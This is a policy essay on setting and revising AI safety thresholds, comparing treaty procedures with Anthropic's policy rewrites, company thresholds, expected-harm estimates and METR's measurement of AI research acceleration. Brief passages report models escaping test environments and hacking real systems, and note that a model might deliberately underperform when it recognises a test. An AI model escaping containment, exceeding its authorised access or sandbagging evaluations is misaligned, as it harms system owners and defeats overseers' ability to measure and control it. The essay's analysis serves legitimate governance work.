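Listing the Novichoks cost almost nobody anything, because no industry makes them. Comparing this with the plutonium value suggests that whether a threshold is revised depends more on the cost of the change than on the formal procedure. AI thresholds will probably be costly to change, as the plutonium value is, because a revision could delay a product worth billions.

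Amending a treaty can take more than a decade, even when governments agree on the change. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in international transport until its members decided in July 2005 to extend it to material stored or used inside a country. The amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of them ratified it, which took until May 2016.

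### What the OPCW's working group found about AI

Diplomats can list only chemicals that someone has already thought of, and AI tools may soon suggest many that nobody has considered. The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI, with 15 members from 14 countries, which worked throughout 2025. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), describes software that already helps chemists plan how to make a compound and predict its toxicity. The OPCW could use such software to anticipate threats outside the schedules, but others could use it to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. The group also expects automated and remotely operated laboratories to spread, which could change the signs of weapons work that inspectors look for.

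Given this pace, the group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". It made 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW should:

- keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories, for instance through regular assessments and expert meetings;
- keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and alert them to the risks;
- work out with members a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI;
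- explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents;
- hire data scientists and software engineers, and use AI, under human review, to process members' declarations.

These steps are sensible, but none would change the schedules or speed up the procedure for amending them. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their slides on the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that the group kept to the science and left political questions to the director-general and the members.

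The OPCW's history shows how slow "continued monitoring" can be. In 2018, its permanent Scientific Advisory Board recommended continuing to assess AI. The board followed up with a two-day workshop in June 2022. The director-general announced the working group in July 2024, and its report came out 20 months later.

### How fast AI moves

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

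The new chemical schedules took almost 20 months to go from proposal to legal force, long enough for the length of tasks AI models can do to double about five and a half times. If the best model could do a one-hour task when diplomats proposed an AI threshold, its successors could do a 44-hour task by the time the threshold applied. Even in the one-year minimum, task length could increase tenfold.

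A longer time horizon does not mean a proportionate increase in danger, and a model's skill at software may be a poor guide to its skill at chemistry. The measure also needs regular updating. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks and was still adding long ones so that the test could measure more capable models. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Regulators who tied a threshold to such a test would have to keep revising the test as well as the threshold.

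### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Companies can revise their safety policies at this pace. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Four versions took effect in the 91 days between 24 February and 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), less time than the time horizon takes to double. A fifth followed in July.

The February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with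 the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research centre, on balance prefers honesty about such constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that version 3.0 also removed the cyberattack category without settling its threshold or safeguards. The May 2025 version had listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left both for later because they were "not clear at present". Anthropic continued to test its models' cyber skills, but no result would require it to act.

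*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from several leading companies escaped their test environments during the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying a new model's release by six weeks and limiting its use by staff. He wrote that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had therefore held back a product over a danger for which its policy had no threshold. The delay is evidence of good faith, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and cannot tell what result would end it.

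Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research even more often:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic judges that its newest model has not crossed the threshold, but finds this increasingly hard to rule out |
| 24 February | The rewrite adopts a new test: whether AI could compress two years of progress into one |
| 2 April | Anthropic clarifies that this means progress in models' abilities, not in researchers' productivity |
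| 8 July | It adds that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help |
| 10 November | It declares the threshold met |

A few days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had argued from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic's declaration, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes from a securities filing, is based on what the company expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones.

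### Telling revision from loosening

A school may lower the pass mark for an exam because one question contained a misprint, or because too many pupils failed. The new mark could be the same in both cases, so a parent who wants to know which happened has to look at how the school reached it. Outsiders can ask similar questions about a risk threshold:

- Did the change come before anyone knew which side of the line the next model would fall on?
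- Can people outside the organisation examine the finding that prompted it?
- Have past revisions moved the line in both directions?
- Does some other duty still cover the danger?
- Did anyone who gains nothing from a looser line have to approve it?

The IAEA failed some of these tests when it loosened its detection goal at a few uranium plants to match what its instruments could measure.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. But it made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, which gives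 outsiders reason to suspect that it relaxed the rule to make compliance easier.

Anthropic had never set a working limit for the cyber category, so dropping the category did not remove one. The change still fails the test of replacement, because no other threshold in the policy covers the danger. The changelog's short entry for version 3.0 does not mention the change.

The AI research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic replaced the old wording two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out a crossing, and the July change made the threshold harder to cross. But Anthropic published a reason for the July change that fits the threshold's stated purpose, which is to catch self-reinforcing AI research. It then declared the threshold met four months later, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. However, the declaration had milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would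 have. Under the current policy, a crossing brings outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and some extra precautions. Anthropic has promised to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if all of them have strong safety measures.

### Ways to keep a threshold current

A standing scientific board can notice a change early only if it receives the information. The OPCW's board said in the early 2010s that it knew too little about the Novichoks to comment on whether they existed. An AI board that relied on published papers would have the same problem, because the most capable models are inside companies. It would need access like METR's and a right to publish more of its findings.

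Governments can also give a body the power to change a threshold without asking every parliament to ratify the change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough, and the result binds every member without ratification. In 1990 they used this power to turn a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying gases into a complete phase-out. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country ratifies. The European Commission has a similar power over the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member states. The United States and China would be less likely to accept a vote they could lose.

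An expiry date forces members to decide whether to renew a threshold. Finke considers a computation limit that ends on a fixed date unless the members extend it. Everyone can verify a date, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could prepare to race in the meantime, and companies would know exactly when to lobby. Finke prefers a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. New START lapsed without a successor, which showed how much the default outcome matters. Negotiators could instead agree that a threshold becomes stricter on its expiry date unless members renew it, so that a deadlock would not free anyone from the limit.

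The chemical treaty's combination of a fixed principle and a changeable annex has the best record. The annex's schedules did not cover the poison used in the Salisbury attack until two years later, which delayed monitoring, but the attack was still illegal because the treaty bans the use of any poison as a weapon. An AI agreement could likewise ban the release of any model that gives serious help with mass killing, and leave the tests and scores to an annex. It would need both parts. Anthropic's current policy relies largely on a principle, that developers should make "a strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

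The annex would need protection from the pressures that Anthropic faced in 2026. One way is to make thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten. A technical body could tighten a threshold within weeks, and the members could overrule it later. To loosen one, the body would have to publish its evidence and wait until after the next round of models, so that nobody could loosen a threshold for a product about to cross it. However, a threshold set too strictly by mistake would last longer, and knowing this, the body might hesitate to tighten one at all.

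## Building a common floor from companies' AI thresholds

A common floor for AI would be a minimum threshold that every developer must meet, measured the same way for all of them. Any developer could set a stricter one. Companies have already written much of what a floor would need. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites METR's survey of twelve developers' safety policies. Nine of the policies had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. But each company set its own thresholds, and one that keeps to a strict threshold can lose business to a rival with a looser one.

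*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues, tries to derive common thresholds from those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It appeared on 20 July 2026 but relied on Anthropic's policies from earlier that year. The table uses Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The OpenAI wording dates from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind wording from September 2025.

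| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biological weapons, upper level | Lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon without the scarce specialists it would otherwise need | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself | None |
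| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks, upper level | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |
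| Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress, or could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost | Achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

### Similar words, different tests

The companies come closest to agreeing on the lower level for biological weapons, where all three describe people of limited skill or means getting serious help with a weapon. But they have judged their own models differently. In May 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it did "not have definitive evidence". Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less helpful to an attacker, or Google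 DeepMind may have treated doubtful cases differently. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies often rely on private tests.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's upper threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. The same model would look more helpful by OpenAI's comparison, since attackers had less capable tools in 2021.

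Companies differ even on who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon of whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the biological tests needed at least one college course in the subject but could not have a degree in it. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree. A biology graduate would therefore be a typical user under Anthropic's threshold but too expert for Amazon's biological tests.

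In the Amazon study, some participants planned with the model and others with ordinary internet searches, and experts graded the plans without knowing which method had been used. Plans written with the model were sometimes rated as highly for instruction as an expert's would be, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over internet searches only for radiological attacks. A company that based its threshold on the quality of instructions could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one that based it on improvement over searches. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison and the decision rule before the study begins.

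Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. In April 2026 it wrote that, read literally, its upper biological threshold covered help that "many models already" gave. Under the version it adopted the following month, a model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. This is more specific, but no standard test could determine whether a model meets it.

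### Converting a threshold into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing misuse thresholds by expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm of a success. The method has four steps, which also work for a much simpler danger, such as a shop wanting to sell a gadget that opens bicycle locks.

1. Estimate the harm without the gadget. If thieves make 1,000 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds and a bicycle costs $500, the expected harm is $50,000.
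2. Estimate the harm with the gadget on open sale, and subtract the first figure. If thieves now make 1,500 attempts and one in five succeeds, the harm is $150,000, so the gadget adds $100,000.
3. Adjust for how the shop sells it. If selling only to locksmiths removes 98 per cent of the added harm, $2,000 remains.
4. Compare the result with a reference. If the town tolerates $5,000, the shop may sell to locksmiths but not to everyone.

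The added harm from one kind of attack is s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀), where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm from each success. The subscript 0 refers to the world without AI and 1 to the world with it. The multiplier s is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, below 1 for a restricted model, and above 1 for a model that people can download and alter. The total added harm is the sum over all kinds of attack.

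The third step is the most useful addition to the companies' thresholds, most of which describe a model without specifying who can use it. A model may be too dangerous to offer to the public but safe enough for a few hospitals or banks.

### The numbers for cyberattacks

The paper takes its figure for harm without AI from an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The estimate combines surveys of victims with spending on defence, and its 90 per cent range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report the crime.

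The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's computers and demand payment, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in all. It then assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60 per cent would succeed, adding $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the model would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it.

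| Who can use the model | Central estimate of added harm per year | Estimate if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the freedom to download and alter it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online, with strong safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
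| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

The reference level of harm is $1 billion, from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. To keep the added harm below that level, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have with public access.

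Anterola and colleagues warn that many of these inputs are their own guesses. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would total $500 billion, and they cite no measurements for the effect of restricting access. Their two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company would succeed are 60 per cent and 8.4 per cent, and they cannot yet explain the gap. The California figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. They also leave out the ways AI helps defenders. They calculate that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from common fraud and simple attacks, about $18 billion of it would remain.

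Other choices lower the estimate. The $12 billion for ransomware covers only harm from the additional attempts. If the existing 50,000 attempts also began to succeed 60 per cent of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation barely distinguishes between models. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords. On the same assumptions, a model that could never break into a simulated company network by itself would still add $49.9 billion under public access, about fifty times the $1 billion reference. A regulator who applied that reference directly would therefore restrict models well below any of the companies' thresholds.

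### A threshold that testers can check

The paper bases its proposed floor on a test, rather than on the dollar figures. In the test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A developer would have to add safeguards if its model completed the whole attack even once within a limit of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, so the first success marks a visible change. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended systems.

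The rule has to specify the token budget because models do better with more computation. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. If the rule left the budget open, a company could test its model with too few tokens and report that it failed at a task that an attacker using more tokens would succeed with.

The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only an 8 per cent chance of failing fifty. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance. They also require the lower end of a statistical range to be above zero, so that a single lucky success does not determine the result. With the method they name, however, one success always puts the lower end above zero. To guard against luck, regulators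 would have to require two or three successes.

### Two models in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show how differently companies can respond to the same danger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The model had completed the simulated attack 2 times in 10, and OpenAI classified it as reaching the lower of the company's two cyber thresholds. OpenAI added safeguards, started a programme to give trusted users fuller access and published its test results.

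Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that it completed the same attack 6 times in 10. An earlier evaluation had put the figure at 3 in 10, and Anthropic's previous model had never succeeded. Mythos Preview had also found a previously unknown flaw in a real operating system by itself. It had crossed the threshold as OpenAI defined it, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks because it had dropped them from its policy in February.

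Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public anyway. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

Anthropic, without a threshold, therefore restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI, which followed its threshold and sold its model widely. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected-harm method gives a rough estimate of about $33 billion in added harm a year for GPT-5.5 with public access and strong filters, and about $0.3 billion for Mythos Preview with access limited to vetted customers. The case does little to show that a company without a threshold will be careless.

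It is better evidence that outsiders cannot predict what such a company will do. Anthropic's policy did not require the restrictions, and it would not have stopped the company from lifting them when a competitor released a similar model. Under the proposed floor, both models would have triggered extra safeguards. But the floor would not have determined how strict those safeguards had to be, which is where the two companies differed most.

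### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar floor for biological weapons, even though the companies' wording is more similar there. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no reliable figures for attempts, successes or harm. Experts can estimate all three, but too few attacks have happened to check their estimates.

The available tests also cover only parts of the problem. An attacker would have to complete several stages, some requiring mainly knowledge and others materials, equipment and practical skill. Leading models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts average about 22 per cent. Results from trials of whole plans are weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 it had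 set in advance as a warning sign. It judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model might have performed below its ability if it recognised the test.

A high score on a knowledge test can therefore mislead. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A model that doubles the chance of completing the planning stage also doubles the overall chance, but that chance remains tiny while the practical stages are hard. The paper concludes that a biological floor should depend on whether a model helps with those practical stages. It also warns that automated laboratories and specialised design software are making them easier, so the overall chance may not stay tiny.

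Setting a common floor still requires a set of expert estimates for each stage, with their uncertainty stated, that several companies accept. A research consortium working on the EU's AI Act is studying how to produce them. Until it succeeds, a regulator could require companies to use the same definition of a novice, the same starting point and the same rule for doubtful cases. This would make the companies' conclusions comparable, though it would not set a floor.

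### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research has no single victim or method of attack, so the paper measures the speed of progress instead of expected harm. The companies' thresholds look far apart, since Anthropic's is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. But Anthropic is describing a year and OpenAI "several months". If that means three months, the two imply the same extra progress:

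- Twice the normal speed for 12 months gives 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than normal.
- Five times the normal speed for three months gives 15 months' worth, also 12 more than normal.

Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's threshold as the floor because it requires faster progress than Anthropic's, so a company that crossed it should also have crossed Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold is vague enough to fit. Anterola and colleagues would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compare it with a fixed past trend. If the trend used for comparison also kept rising, a steady acceleration might never stand out.

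They tried the method on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index:

1. The model scored 161. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. That is 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year.
2. Between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had gained about 16.4 points a year.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.7, well below 5.

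The test is easy to repeat, but it has a large gap. A company that improved its models at four times the normal speed would never cross the floor, even after making four years' worth of progress in one year. Regulators could close the gap by counting the extra progress over any period of up to a year and setting the limit at 12 months' worth. The method also measures only past progress, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. And it can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips, although faster progress would make other AI dangers harder to manage whatever its cause.

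### Anthropic's declaration and METR's assessment

Events in November 2026 tested such a measure in practice. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November it replaced this warning with its declaration, based on expected progress, that it had met the threshold. According to a report dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

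METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to prepare it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

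METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

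Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of its rate of progress, which falls well within the estimated range of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, so the measurement alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, so the company could declare a crossing without waiting for better data. The proposed common floor has no such provision. At 1.9 times the earlier rate for about a year, Anthropic had gained roughly 11 extra months of progress, almost as much as the floor is meant to catch. But its speed was far below the fivefold increase that would trigger the floor.

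An earlier disagreement shows how much can depend on a small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup at just below a factor of 2 and added that it might plausibly be higher than 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

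Readers cannot check most of this for themselves, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR was still allowed to disclose that material was missing and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

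### Deciding how much risk to accept

Expected harm and speed of progress give regulators something to measure, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer advice on how to choose it. They work at the University of California, Berkeley, and drew on meetings with researchers, companies, civil society and government. Their main recommendations are to:

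- leave a margin of safety, because estimates of risk and of safeguards are uncertain;
- test abilities that have both good and harmful uses, including how they combine with one another and with other models;
- define a "minimal" and a "substantial" increase in risk by comparison with a suitable starting point;
- estimate both the likelihood and the severity of each kind of harm, and add qualitative judgement where numbers are weak;
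- decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are intolerable;
- settle thresholds with people from outside the company, and make developers show that their models are safe.

The first recommendation would have helped in the dispute over 1.97. If Anthropic's extra duties had begun at, say, 1.5, an estimate just below 2 would have triggered them without any argument over the second decimal place.

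Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds set soon and on the cautious side. They define intolerable risk much more broadly than the companies do. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After consultation they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, arguing that a narrow focus on future catastrophes would neglect damage from models already in use. That concern is reasonable for AI policy as a whole, but the broader definition is a drawback for a common floor. Governments that can agree on biological weapons may disagree deeply about discrimination, and a longer list gives each of them more reasons to refuse.

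The European Union has gone furthest in turning such advice into rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A signatory must decide in advance what would make each serious risk acceptable, normally by defining measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also allow a safety margin. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from sale.

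The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic must therefore set criteria for cyberattacks under the code, even though its own policy contains none. It addresses such legal requirements in separate documents.

But the code sets a common procedure without a common floor, because each company chooses its own levels. Two signatories could set very different limits for the same danger and both comply, provided they justified them. Jackson and colleagues criticised the code for requesting "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, which leaves a similar gap.

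### Who could make a floor binding

California's law is weaker than the European code on this point. It lets developers choose their own thresholds, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its thresholds but not for setting them too loosely. A company could therefore stay within the law by raising its threshold before releasing a model.

Anterola and colleagues see two possible routes to enforcement, a stronger successor to the California law or the EU's AI Act. The European route is further along. The act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the European Commission can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If the Commission and the signatories wrote a shared cyber test into the next version of the code, the largest American developers would have a strong reason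 to use it everywhere. A company could still decline to sign and try to show that it complied with the act in another way, as Meta did in 2025.

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are good enough, and that countries align their standards of evidence. In November its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These proposals are consistent with its argument that one company cannot safely stop alone. But a leading company may gain from rules that its smaller competitors find expensive, so legislators have reason to seek other advice too.

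None of this would bind developers in China that do not sell in Europe or the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. A UN body would have more legitimacy in Beijing than a European regulator, and it could publish a floor for everyone. But the General Assembly cannot force companies or governments to comply, so national regulators would have to write the floor into their own law. The United States and China could do this separately, using the same test and limit, before they agreed on any international inspectorate.

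National law would also have to cover models that companies have not released. The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the market, but a developer can use a model to speed up its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. To enforce a floor on automated research, a regulator would need a legal right to enter the company's premises and see the evidence, including commercially sensitive material.
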